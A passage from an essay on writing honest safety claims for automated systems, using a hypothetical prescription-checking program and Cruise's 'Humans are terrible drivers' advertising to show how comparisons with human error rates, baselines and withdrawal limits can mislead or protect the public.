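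There is less trial evidence for the lines on dates, conditions and outside checks, which rest on experience with cases such as Tesla's comparison of crash rates on different kinds of roads. The trial in Kazakhstan suggests that a minister's assurance would be a poor substitute for the auditors' report, though the trial concerned a vaccine and did not test independent audits. The version number matters because the next update could make the checker worse while the old claim is still posted in the pharmacy.

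The withdrawal rule is the part of a safety statement that companies are least likely to volunteer. Its limit of 10 errors per million comes from the pharmacists' error rate, so the ministry would have to keep measuring how they perform by hand and change the limit if they lost their skill. Writing the rule before any scandal gives officials something to follow during one. The rule could also make a scandal worse if the public read it as a promise that the checker would never come close to the limit. No trial has settled which effect is larger.

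### When human failings sell a poor system

In July 2023, three months before its car dragged the woman in San Francisco, Cruise ran full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". The headline gave no information about Cruise's cars, so any driverless car company could have used it. Stoeckel's warning that AI can seem acceptable merely by comparison with people applies here, even though Cruise also claimed to have fewer collisions than human drivers.

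A second, poor checker might make 95 serious errors in 10 million prescriptions, compared with the pharmacists' 100. Its maker could still truthfully advertise that pharmacists miss hundreds of dangerous prescriptions every year, and this claim would help the poor checker as much as the good one. Publishing the two error rates side by side protects buyers, because they can see that the difference is small and could easily be chance.

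A seller can also compare the checker with people who perform poorly. If pharmacists normally make 10 errors per million but make 20 at the end of a night shift, a checker that makes 15 looks like an improvement only over the tired pharmacists. Patients should expect a comparison with whoever would do the work without the checker. For a checker used only at night, that means tired pharmacists.

The objection grows stronger as a system ages. After twenty years, the old checker may still make "75% fewer errors than pharmacists", while the rival's makes 1 error per million prescriptions. The ministry could keep defending the old checker by citing the 400 errors a year that pharmacists used to make, even though it now lets through 60 avoidable errors a year. The pharmacists' record is a good reason not to return to hand checking, but it doesn't justify keeping the older checker. Once independent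 auditors have counted the rival's errors in ordinary pharmacies, the ministry should print that rate beside the pharmacists' in the first line of its claim.
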